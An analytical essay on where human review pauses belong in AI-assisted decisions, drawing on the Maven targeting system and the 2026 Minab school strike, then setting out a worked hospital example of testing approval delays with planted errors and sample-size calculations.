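| Assessment | Staff examine what the weapon hit and whom it harmed | Congress requires an annual report on civilian casualties |

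Commanders must distinguish a barracks from a school, but two of the checks that could show which one a target is are optional. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes a former senior intelligence official who considers it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Careful commanders may vet targets without being required to, but a check that depends on custom is easy to drop when time is short.

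Legal review depends on earlier steps having identified the target correctly. A lawyer can judge whether the law permits an attack on a naval headquarters, but will approve the wrong building if the file lists a school as a headquarters. Military experts interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the military would have removed the Minab site from its target list if anyone had identified it as a school.

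### What Maven speeds up

The name Maven refers to two kinds of software. Project Maven began as a Pentagon program to recognize objects in drone footage and other images. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is a planning platform that combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images, radar and written reports. According to Albergotti, staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, and the system can suggest and rank targets and compare munitions.

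Image recognition helps most with targets that move or that nobody has found yet. In February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. According to Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, this was the first time the US military had publicly said this about individual strikes. The planning platform matters more for a building already on a target list, because nobody needs to find it.

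Before the attack on Iran, the platform cut the time for much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. That work includes judging how each target fits the aims of the operation. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. These rates show how much checking a review staff of fixed size would have faced, but not how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked at once and some had done their part years earlier.

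Accounts differ on how much of the target selection a language model did. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarized documents, and says such models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. Either way, unless verification also speeds up, faster nomination means that targets queue for review or reviewers spend less time on each.

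### The strike on Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds late on a Saturday morning. The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), satellite images show that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that the school had an outdoor play area by 2017. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

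American intelligence still classified the site as a military facility. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a software tool that had no link to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. According to a letter to the defense secretary, published by Senator Tim Kaine's office, the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target after the analyst raised the concern. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites a CNN report that analysts could not update all of the target information before the war began.

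Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media reported 168, and in April the county prosecutor lowered the figure to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), written before the prosecutor's revision, gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

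The Pentagon has kept its findings private. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and a general from outside Central Command then took charge of a formal investigation. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, although it had been almost complete for months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Outsiders know about the report only from anonymous officials, who may have their own reasons for emphasizing some failures over others.

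A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had acted recklessly by failing to verify the target. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, not the base next door. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

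According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN mission says the United States relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The Pentagon officials instead describe an old intelligence entry that nobody had corrected. These two errors call for checks at different times, because an entry about a building can stay wrong for ten years, while a report about a person's whereabouts can become wrong in an hour. In both accounts, nobody properly established what the building was.

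### The dispute about AI

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said that people had compiled the target list over decades, that analysts had missed or failed to record public information about the school, and that software comparing satellite images would probably have detected the changes.

Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation attributed a larger role to AI. They said some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

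Both accounts can be true. People created the error and failed to correct it. Maven then carried the old label forward, and the school appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff who thought the software had checked the age of the data had less reason to check it themselves. They relied too much on the recommendation, and also on a check that the software may never have performed. A screen listing the checks still outstanding for each target might have corrected that belief, and would have added almost no delay.

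### Which check could have caught the error

The error would have been easiest to catch in 2019, when someone noticed it. That would have required no extra waiting before the strike, only a link between the two systems and a rule that a doubt about a site suspends it as a target until somebody resolves the doubt. This automatic halt would also need a limit on false alarms, because analysts who log every minor change, such as a new shed, could suspend much of the target list.

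Later reviews were less likely to catch errors if they used the same entry. A reviewer who checks a target against its file can catch a mistyped coordinate, but can't tell from the file that the target's description is out of date. Each further review counts the same evidence again and makes the problem worse, because a target that has passed five reviews looks safer than one that has passed two.

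A hypothetical example shows how little repeating a review can add. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are wrong. Four of these errors are visible in the file, and the other six can be seen only in outside evidence, such as a new satellite image. Each ordinary review catches 60% of the errors visible in the file, while a check against a new image catches 60% of both kinds. Assume, generously, that reviewers work independently.

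| Reviews | Errors visible in the file that remain | Other errors that remain | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three reviews of the file | 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| The same, with a longer third review that catches 80% | 0.1 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Four reviews of the file | 0.1 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Two reviews of the file and one check against a new image | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

Giving the last reviewer more time prevents about as many errors as adding a fourth reviewer, but neither prevents many. Replacing one review with a check against new information prevents more than half of the remaining errors without adding a step.

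Vetting, one of two optional checks that could have brought in new information at Minab, is supposed to test the underlying intelligence. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started the formal vetting process. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

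The other was the civilian-harm review. The United States had no standard framework for such work until 2022, according to ProPublica. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the specialists checked that targets were military sites, helped compile "no-strike" lists of places such as schools, and reported where civilians were concentrated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning.

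Those officials don't know whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. A review seems more likely to have raised them than another look at the file, because mapping civilians means asking what stands at a location now. The cuts also reduced how much the team could have checked. If a basic check took 20 minutes, 1,000 targets would take 333 hours. Ten people working 12 hours a day could finish in under three days, but one person would need almost four weeks.

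A small team would therefore have had to choose which targets to examine closely. The age of the evidence would be a reasonable criterion, since the computer may already hold the date of each image. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery for Minab was seven years old, so a five-year limit would have flagged it. If a fifth of the targets had exceeded the limit, one person could have checked those 200 in less than six days. The limit would have to count from the last new image rather than the last review, because otherwise each revalidation would have made the old information look fresh.

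### Why a longer wait at final approval might not have worked

Human reviewers normally look over planned targets in the last day or two before a strike. If they had noticed something odd at Minab, they would normally have asked for software to compare recent and older satellite images. But someone had to become suspicious first, and Albergotti points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to. Doubling the review time would not by itself have given them a reason to question the file, which looked complete.

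The reported age of the imagery complicates this argument. Images from 2019 should have shown the painted playground that a commercial satellite had photographed the year before. If reviewers had such an image, a more careful look could have exposed the error without new information. A reviewer can confirm in a few seconds that an image matches the coordinates in the file, so it would have helped to ask for a description of the building's present use, which would have had to account for the football pitch. This is speculation, because the public accounts don't say which images each reviewer saw, but it's a reason not to dismiss a late pause entirely.

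When a commander approved the whole list, each target was one of hundreds. Spending an extra minute on each of 1,000 targets would have taken nearly 17 hours, and a minute with a one-line label would not have revealed a school. The commander would have done better to spend an hour on a list of targets with old evidence or no vetting.

A delay could have saved lives even if the planners had still attacked the wrong building. The school had begun sending its pupils home because the war had started. Parents told reporters that the strike came about 30 minutes or less after the first notice, according to Airwars, and many families had not arrived. If the missiles had come two hours later, fewer children would probably have been inside. But the planners would have had no reason to wait unless they knew the building was a school.

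A fixed building also loses little military value during a check. Holding back one of the first day's 1,000 targets would have left the rest of the list unchanged, and a building would still have been there the next morning, though a mobile missile launcher might have moved. The Trump administration wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which explains the hurry over the campaign as a whole but not over every target. Human Rights Watch argues that the military had an obligation to take all feasible precautions even if nobody meant to hit a school. Feasibility depends partly on the time available, and the side with the duty to verify targets had also chosen when to attack.

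### What the American rules require

The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems (Directive 3000.09) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. As Military Times summarizes it, the requirement is about judgment, which nobody can measure in seconds. ARI's proposed five-second minimum would be easier to enforce, but it would have made no difference at Minab, where the error had been in the database for years.

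The directive covers weapons, but Maven influences people before they choose one. Witnesses at a congressional hearing worried about that earlier influence, Military Times reported. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that an approval button doesn't prove control, because the person pressing it may lack the time, information or ability to challenge the machine. She wants tests under realistic time pressure to show whether operators can interrupt a system and investigators can trace its decisions afterwards.

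Another account from the hearing describes a pause that worked. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader named Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison needed only a moment because he could see something in the man's face that he could not tell from the gunfire. This is one story, told because it ended well, and soldiers who hesitate for the same reason can also die.

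During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most American surveillance was focused on his compound. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to report that Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost an arm and said they had been farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people in it. A ten-second wait would have helped only if someone had used it to find out who they were.

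### Somalia and the problem of comparison

Individual cases can't show whether such software makes mistakes more or less common. Shabibi examines this question in Somalia, where American special forces introduced Maven's AI at an airbase in December 2017. He finds that harm to civilians increased, and he finds no evidence that the AI reduced it.

That should count against claims that the technology had already made strikes safer, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The number of American strikes that Maven assisted is still classified, so outsiders can compare periods but can't reliably compare strikes planned with and without it. The number of strikes, the rules for approving them and the quality of casualty reports may also have changed in the same period.

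A change in the number of strikes could by itself make a before-and-after comparison of civilian deaths misleading. If 30 strikes killed 12 civilians before the software arrived and 60 strikes killed 21 afterwards, total deaths would have risen by 75% while deaths per strike fell from 0.40 to 0.35. The total describes the harm to Somalis. Deaths per strike is closer to a measure of accuracy, although it would also change if commanders started choosing different targets.

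Conditions in Somalia may also have been unusual. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the conflict was "more of a free-for-all" than the wars in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Looser control could have raised civilian harm with or without the software, and stricter reviewers elsewhere might have caught more of its mistakes.

Better records would help show how many errors human review catches. The Pentagon has to report on civilian casualties each year, but the law doesn't specifically require it to say whether AI contributed. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that information. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, wants reviews after each operation to establish whether AI-assisted systems identified the intended targets accurately. Calculating a catch rate would also require records of the errors that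 reviewers caught before a strike, as well as those they missed.

The military's capacity for this work seems to have shrunk. According to Military Times, an inspector general's review in May 2026 found that the department had lost or reassigned civilian-harm staff, funding for a platform to manage the data had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

### How planners spend the time that software saves

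When software can prepare a target in minutes, planners can use the saved hours to examine each target more closely or to attack more targets. Suppose a staff has 400 working hours before an operation. Preparing a target takes two hours by hand or six minutes with software, and 1% of proposed targets are wrong. In this invented example, an 18-minute check catches 35% of the errors, a 30-minute check catches 50%, and a check of nearly two and a half hours catches 80%.

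| Use of the 400 hours | Targets | Check per target | Wrong targets attacked | Per 1,000 proposed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| By hand | 160 | 30 min | 0.8 | 5 |
| Software, same number of targets | 160 | 144 min | 0.3 | 2 |
| Software, same length of check | 667 | 30 min | 3.3 | 5 |
| Software, 1,000 targets | 1,000 | 18 min | 6.5 | 6.5 |

In the third row, planners could truthfully report an unchanged error rate while attacking four times as many wrong targets. If they aimed for 1,000 targets, both the error rate and the number of wrong targets would rise. More strikes can have military benefits, such as destroying missiles before launch, which planners would have to weigh against the additional errors. The example also assumes that longer checks use new information. If reviewers spent the 144 minutes rereading the file, the second row would look much more like the first.

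In February 2026, most of the saving from Maven seems to have gone into striking faster and hitting more targets. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, and its order reduced the time for finalizing targets. But the cuts to the civilian-harm teams were a separate decision, and using Maven didn't require them. A command with a full review staff could have used the same software differently.

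Software can also do some of the checking. Feldstein told the hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing each target with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This would be well suited to catching an error like the one at Minab, because it uses a source independent of the target database and can run on the whole list long before the last day. It would work less well if a school were missing from public maps, or if an enemy planted false listings to protect a base.

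Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for facts that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said it has already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for how many it misses or how often it raises false alarms. Some staff expected Maven to make such checks before February, apparently without good reason. Now that it does, they may look less closely at targets without a warning.

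## How to test where a pause goes and how long it lasts

A designer can rule out many badly placed pauses before running an experiment, by working backwards from the errors. One workable procedure has five steps:

1. List the errors that matter and the last point at which someone can reverse each one.
2. Find where and when the facts that would reveal each error are available.
3. Propose a position, a duration and something for the person to do.
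4. Test the proposals against each other and against no pause.
5. Keep measuring after deployment, and test again when the system changes.

Suppose a group of hospitals uses software that recommends doses of an intravenous drug based on each patient's weight and kidney tests. A doctor approves the dose, the pharmacy takes about 30 minutes to prepare it, and a nurse starts the drip. Patients need the drug within an hour of the recommendation. This example and its figures are invented.

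### Working backwards from the errors

| Error | Last chance to reverse it | Where the revealing fact is |
|---|---|---|
| Order in the wrong patient's record | Before the drip starts | The doctor knows whom she has just examined |
| Dose based on a mistyped weight | Before the drip starts | Earlier weights in the patient's record |
| Dose based on an old kidney test | Before the drip starts, though the doctor can still lower later doses | The laboratory's computer, sometimes only after approval |
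| Right dose, too late | Before the hour runs out | The clock and the pharmacy's queue |

A single pause won't catch all three dosing errors. They share a deadline, but the facts that would reveal them are in different places. An identity check belongs at the start of the order, while the doctor still has in mind the patient she has just seen. A newer kidney result may arrive after approval, too late for a pause there to catch it, so the computer can look for one just before the pharmacy releases the drug and stop the order only if the result changes the dose. This check runs while the pharmacy is preparing the drug, so it delays nobody unless it stops the order.

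A pause between recommendation and approval suits the mistyped-weight error, because a busy doctor may click before she looks at the earlier weights. The hospitals propose two versions. In one, the "approve" button stays disabled for five seconds, with the earlier weights shown beside it. In the other, the doctor has to type the patient's previous weight before she can approve the dose, which takes about 12 seconds. The hospitals reject a third idea, reweighing every patient, because the slowest orders already take 58 of the 60 minutes.

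### What to measure

Besides the catch rate, the hospitals need four measures:

- Wrong rejections: the share of correct recommendations that the doctor rejects.
- Late actions: the share of patients who get the drug after the deadline.
- Total time: the time from the recommendation to the drip, including any wait behind other paused orders.
- Workload: how many cases each doctor handles in an hour, and how much effort she says they take.

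The rate at which doctors agree with the software can't replace these measures, because a doctor who accepts all its advice has a perfect agreement rate but catches none of its errors. Even so, eight of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported agreement, and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing the advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

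Another difficulty arises when a person would have given the AI's answer anyway. As von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, point out, nobody can then tell whether the person relied on it. They use two scores that count only disagreements:

- When the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, how often did the person keep their answer?
- When the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, how often did the person switch?

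Ideally both scores would be 100%. But collecting a first answer is itself a pause before the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected one. If the hospitals ask for first answers in a trial of the five-second wait, they will be testing two pauses together, so they should ask only if they plan to use both.

An approval log has a similar weakness. Very fast approvals suggest carelessness, but an approval after 12 seconds doesn't show whether the doctor spent that time comparing the weights or answering a colleague's question.

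### Random assignment and planted errors

The hospitals randomly assign 240 doctors to four groups and give each doctor 50 simulated cases, five of which contain a mistyped weight. Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance before the test, so any clear difference in results should come from the pause. Assigning doctors works better here than assigning individual cases, because a doctor who sees the pause on only some cases may relax when it doesn't appear.

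Assigning doctors to different pauses is a weak test if the groups end up behaving alike. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) reports a trial in which 3,356 clinicians could open either one patient record at a time or up to four. The rates of wrong-patient orders were almost equal, at 90.7 per 100,000 ordering sessions in the one-record group and 88.0 in the four-record group. But clinicians allowed four records had only one open in 66% of sessions, so the trial was a weak test of whether opening several records is dangerous. A trial of a five-second lockout would have the same problem if most doctors already took six seconds, so the hospitals should record how long each doctor actually waits.

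Researchers who plant errors can calculate a catch rate because they know how many errors there were. Each case should contain an error for some doctors and not for others; otherwise, one group may happen to get easier errors. Su and colleagues did this with four versions of their passage-judging test. Planted errors can't show how often real errors occur, or whether doctors would catch a kind that nobody thought to plant.

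The hospitals get these results:

| | No pause | Five-second wait | Typing the weight | Wait as long as typing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Catch rate | 40% | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Doses after the deadline | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Doctor's time per case | 20 s | 23 s | 32 s | 32 s |
| Rated effort, out of 100 | 35 | 36 | 50 | 38 |

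The software was wrong in 10% of the simulated cases but is wrong in only 2% of real ones, so the hospitals have to recalculate the totals. In 1,000 real cases, typing the weight would stop six more wrong doses than no pause would, but it would add about five wrong rejections and three late doses. Typing is worthwhile if a wrong dose does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a wrong rejection or a late dose. The hospitals judge it about twice as harmful, so they choose typing. The real catch rate may be lower than in the trial, because people have less reason to look hard when errors are rare.

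### Separating time from effort

The doctors in the last column of the table had a matched delay, like Su and colleagues' time-matched group. Their catch rate rose by 15 percentage points, compared with 30 for typing, so about half of the benefit of typing came from the delay alone.

Su and colleagues recruited this group later. The hospitals avoid that by timing a few doctors in a pilot and then assigning everyone at once. They also copy the whole range of waiting times, since a fixed 12-second wait would remove the very short and very long ones. Even with matched delays, some doctors will check the weight during an empty wait, so the comparison will understate how much checking helps.

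In the trial of identity checks by Adelman and colleagues, retyping the patient's identity reduced the odds of a wrong-patient event by 40%, compared with 16% for clicking to confirm it. Some of the difference may come from the extra time that retyping took, which the trial did not control for.

A trial should also include the best alternative that needs no pause. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of a wrong-patient event in a children's hospital system when the patient's record included a photograph. Retyping produced the same reduction, but the photograph study was observational and the hospitals differed. A direct comparison could show whether doctors need to retype anything.

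### Realistic load and staged introduction

A simulation can include dangerous errors without risk to patients, but the working conditions have to be realistic. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) attributes 80.6% of wrong-patient orders to interruptions, based on interviews with clinicians, and only 10.6% to clicking on a neighbouring name in a list. A doctor who works through simulated cases in a quiet room therefore never encounters the most common cause. The hospitals add phone calls, questions from nurses and a queue of waiting orders. Even then, the doctors know that no patient is at risk and may expect a trick.

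Staged introduction tests the pause in real work. The hospitals switch it on in a few wards each month, in random order, and compare each ward with its own past and with wards still waiting. This reveals problems that a one-hour simulation can't, such as staff working around the pause or becoming habituated to it. The comparison is less reliable if a ward gets the pause and new staff in the same month.

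The test also has to measure the kind of error the pause is meant to catch. Lambert (2022) tracked weekly orders before and after two health systems introduced alerts for drugs with no matching diagnosis in the patient's record. After the alerts were introduced, there were fewer events suggesting a wrong drug, but no significant change in those suggesting a wrong patient. If the study had counted only wrong-patient events, it would have found no significant effect from the alerts.

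Both kinds of real-world trial need a plan for stopping early, because a pause can increase errors. In the 2019 trial, a safety committee was to review the data partway through in case the restriction made errors more common, according to the trial's registration, Montefiore Einstein's *Risk of Wrong-Patient Errors With Multiple Records Open*.

### Counting errors by their corrections

In real work nobody has a list of every error, and voluntary reports miss most of them. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 2723* cites a study in which staff had reported only four of 393 cases of patient harm. Hospitals therefore use a computer search called retract-and-reorder. It finds cases where a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next ten. The first order was most likely for the wrong patient.

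Adelman and colleagues validated the search by asking clinicians about the events it flagged. They confirmed 170 of 223 as wrong-patient orders, or 76.2%. The 2026 framework by Spector and colleagues sets out the method in more detail:

1. The computer searches for new events every 30 minutes.
2. A researcher phones the clinician within six hours and asks open questions about what happened.
3. Two other clinicians independently judge whether the order was an error, and count doubtful cases as false alarms.
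4. The researchers look for patterns in the false alarms and adjust the search to exclude them.

False alarms make a pause look less effective than it is. If 76% of events are real errors and a pause prevents 30% of those, the number of events falls by only about 23%.

A more serious weakness is that the search finds only errors that the same clinician notices and corrects quickly. It misses errors that reach the patient and errors that pharmacists catch. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) describes one study in which pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the medication errors identified.

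Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors*, tried to find out how many errors reach the patient. Among 293,039 orders for scans that use radiation, they found 148 retract-and-reorder events and three reports of patients who received radiation by mistake. Those three reports make up about 2% of the known errors, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 6%. It could be higher if hospitals failed to report some cases. The figure may also not apply to drugs, which a nurse can give within minutes.

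Spector and colleagues argue that near misses are a good substitute because they have the same causes as harmful errors and are up to 100 times as common. Garrod and colleagues accept the shared causes but warn against treating the two as the same. For a pause, the difference can matter a great deal, because

events counted = errors made × share that the clinician notices and corrects in time

Suppose doctors make 100 errors and quickly correct 80 of them. A new pause reduces the errors to 90, but doctors trust it and look less carefully afterwards, so they correct only 54. Quickly corrected errors have fallen by about a third, while uncorrected errors have risen from 20 to 36. A hospital that counts only the quickly corrected errors could mistake this for an improvement. It can guard against that by also tracking the errors that pharmacists and nurses catch.

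The same kind of search can find other mistakes, such as a dose that a doctor orders and soon changes. In the invented hospitals, it would catch some mistyped weights, but it would also flag doses that doctors changed because a new kidney result had arrived, which Spector and colleagues would class as false alarms. Independent validation would also help, since Garrod and colleagues found that all 15 studies in their review came from the United States and that a small group of researchers wrote many of them.

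### How many cases a test needs

Wrong-patient orders are rare, so a trial needs a great many orders to tell a real improvement from chance. The usual formula, which appears in a presentation from the Society for Clinical Trials, gives the number for each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

- p₁ and p₂ are the error rates without and with the pause.
- 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none.
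- 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

Green and colleagues found a fall from 2.0 to 1.4 errors per 1,000 orders. For a fall of that size, the bracket is 0.001996 + 0.001398 = 0.003394 and the squared difference is 0.0006² = 0.00000036, which gives about 74,000 orders per group, or 148,000 in all. The five emergency departments in a study cited by the National Quality Forum placed about 3.46 million orders in two and a half years, so they would reach that total in less than six weeks. Adelman and colleagues found a lower rate across a whole medical centre, 58 per 100,000. At that rate, detecting a 30% fall would take about 255,000 orders per group.

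These figures assume that orders are independent, but a careless or overworked doctor may make several errors. To correct for this, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of orders per doctor and ρ measures how similar one doctor's orders are. If each doctor places 370 orders and ρ is only 0.005, the factor is about 2.8, and the trial needs roughly 210,000 orders per group instead of 74,000. Recruiting more doctors helps more than collecting extra orders from the same ones.

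Broadening the definition of an event can further reduce the sample a trial needs. For orders with the wrong frequency, Spector and colleagues compared counting cancellations within five minutes with counting those within 30. The longer limit more than doubled the number of events, while the share that were real errors fell only from 88% to 86%. The required sample dropped from about 126,000 orders to 61,000, assuming independent orders.

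Military errors can be far too rare for this approach. Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns in the 2003 war came to about one per 20,000 coalition sorties. Detecting whether a pause halved that rate would take about 940,000 sorties per group, or 46 wars of that size for both groups combined. Researchers can instead plant errors and measure the catch rate directly. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes only about 95 planted errors per group, if they are independent.

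An armed force should plant such errors in an exercise, never in a live target list, and hide them the way real ones are hidden. In a test for a mistake like Minab, the file should look complete and consistent, and only a new image or a call to someone outside should show that the building is a school. Planting a mistyped coordinate would test a different skill.

An audit can show how common such mistakes are, which an exercise can't. Suppose analysts check a random 1,000 entries in the target database against fresh images and find ten wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of similar errors in exercises, about four wrong entries in every 1,000 would get past them. Analysts can make this rough estimate before an error causes a disaster.

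### From students and simulators to real work

Most experiments on AI advice use members of the public, and seven of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review also used simulated AI. In about half, the researchers acknowledged that their participants or tasks limited the results. How much the choice of participants matters depends on who will use the system. Von Felten and colleagues tested a tool for telling colds, influenza and dengue apart on members of the public, who would also be the users of a symptom checker. But members of the public are poor stand-ins for radiologists, who know more and have had years to form habits.

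The direction of a pause's effect probably carries over to new settings better than its size. In Gould and colleagues' experiments, longer lockouts reduced missed errors in the laboratory and online, but each second helped only about half as much online. Results from students are therefore a reasonable guide to which pauses to test on professionals, but a poor one for choosing between five seconds and eight. Even results from professionals may not transfer well between workplaces. The National Quality Forum's worksheet lists retract-and-reorder rates from 64 to 163 per 100,000 across six hospitals and health systems, so the number of errors that the same pause could prevent may differ widely between them.

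Simulators work best for testing whether people can finish in time and whether they can find the error. They are less suited to predicting how attentive people will be during routine work six months later.

### Monitoring and retesting

After deployment, the invented hospitals plant one error in every 200 recommendations. If a doctor approves a planted error, the software removes it before the pharmacy sees the order. At 500 recommendations a day, the hospitals need about five weeks to collect 85 planted errors, which gives them a good chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50%. The same formula gives an exact requirement of about 91, assuming they compare two equal periods. They also check a sample of rejected recommendations, count late doses and ask doctors about workarounds.

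A new version of the AI may call for a new test, even if the screen and the pause stay the same, because a catch rate applies only to the combination of people and model that was tested. Von Felten and colleagues had the same 46 people use two versions of their tool, one trained on balanced data and one on data with too many cases of dengue. People were worse at judging when to rely on the second version, while practice with the first improved their judgement.

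The hospitals can do part of the retest without doctors by running the old and new models on the same set of past cases. If the new model makes the same kinds of error less often, they can recalculate. If its error rate is 1% instead of 2%, for example, typing the weight stops three more wrong doses per 1,000 cases but still adds about five wrong rejections and three late doses. Since the hospitals judge a wrong dose only twice as harmful as either of those, they should now drop the typing.

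If the new model makes different errors, such as failing to account for a second drug the patient takes, the hospitals have to return to the first step and find out where a doctor could learn about that drug before the drip starts. Recalculating isn't enough, because nobody has measured whether doctors catch the omission, and typing the patient's weight won't help them see it. A new deadline, a redesigned screen or a large cut in staff would also justify another test, because each can change the results even if the model stays the same.
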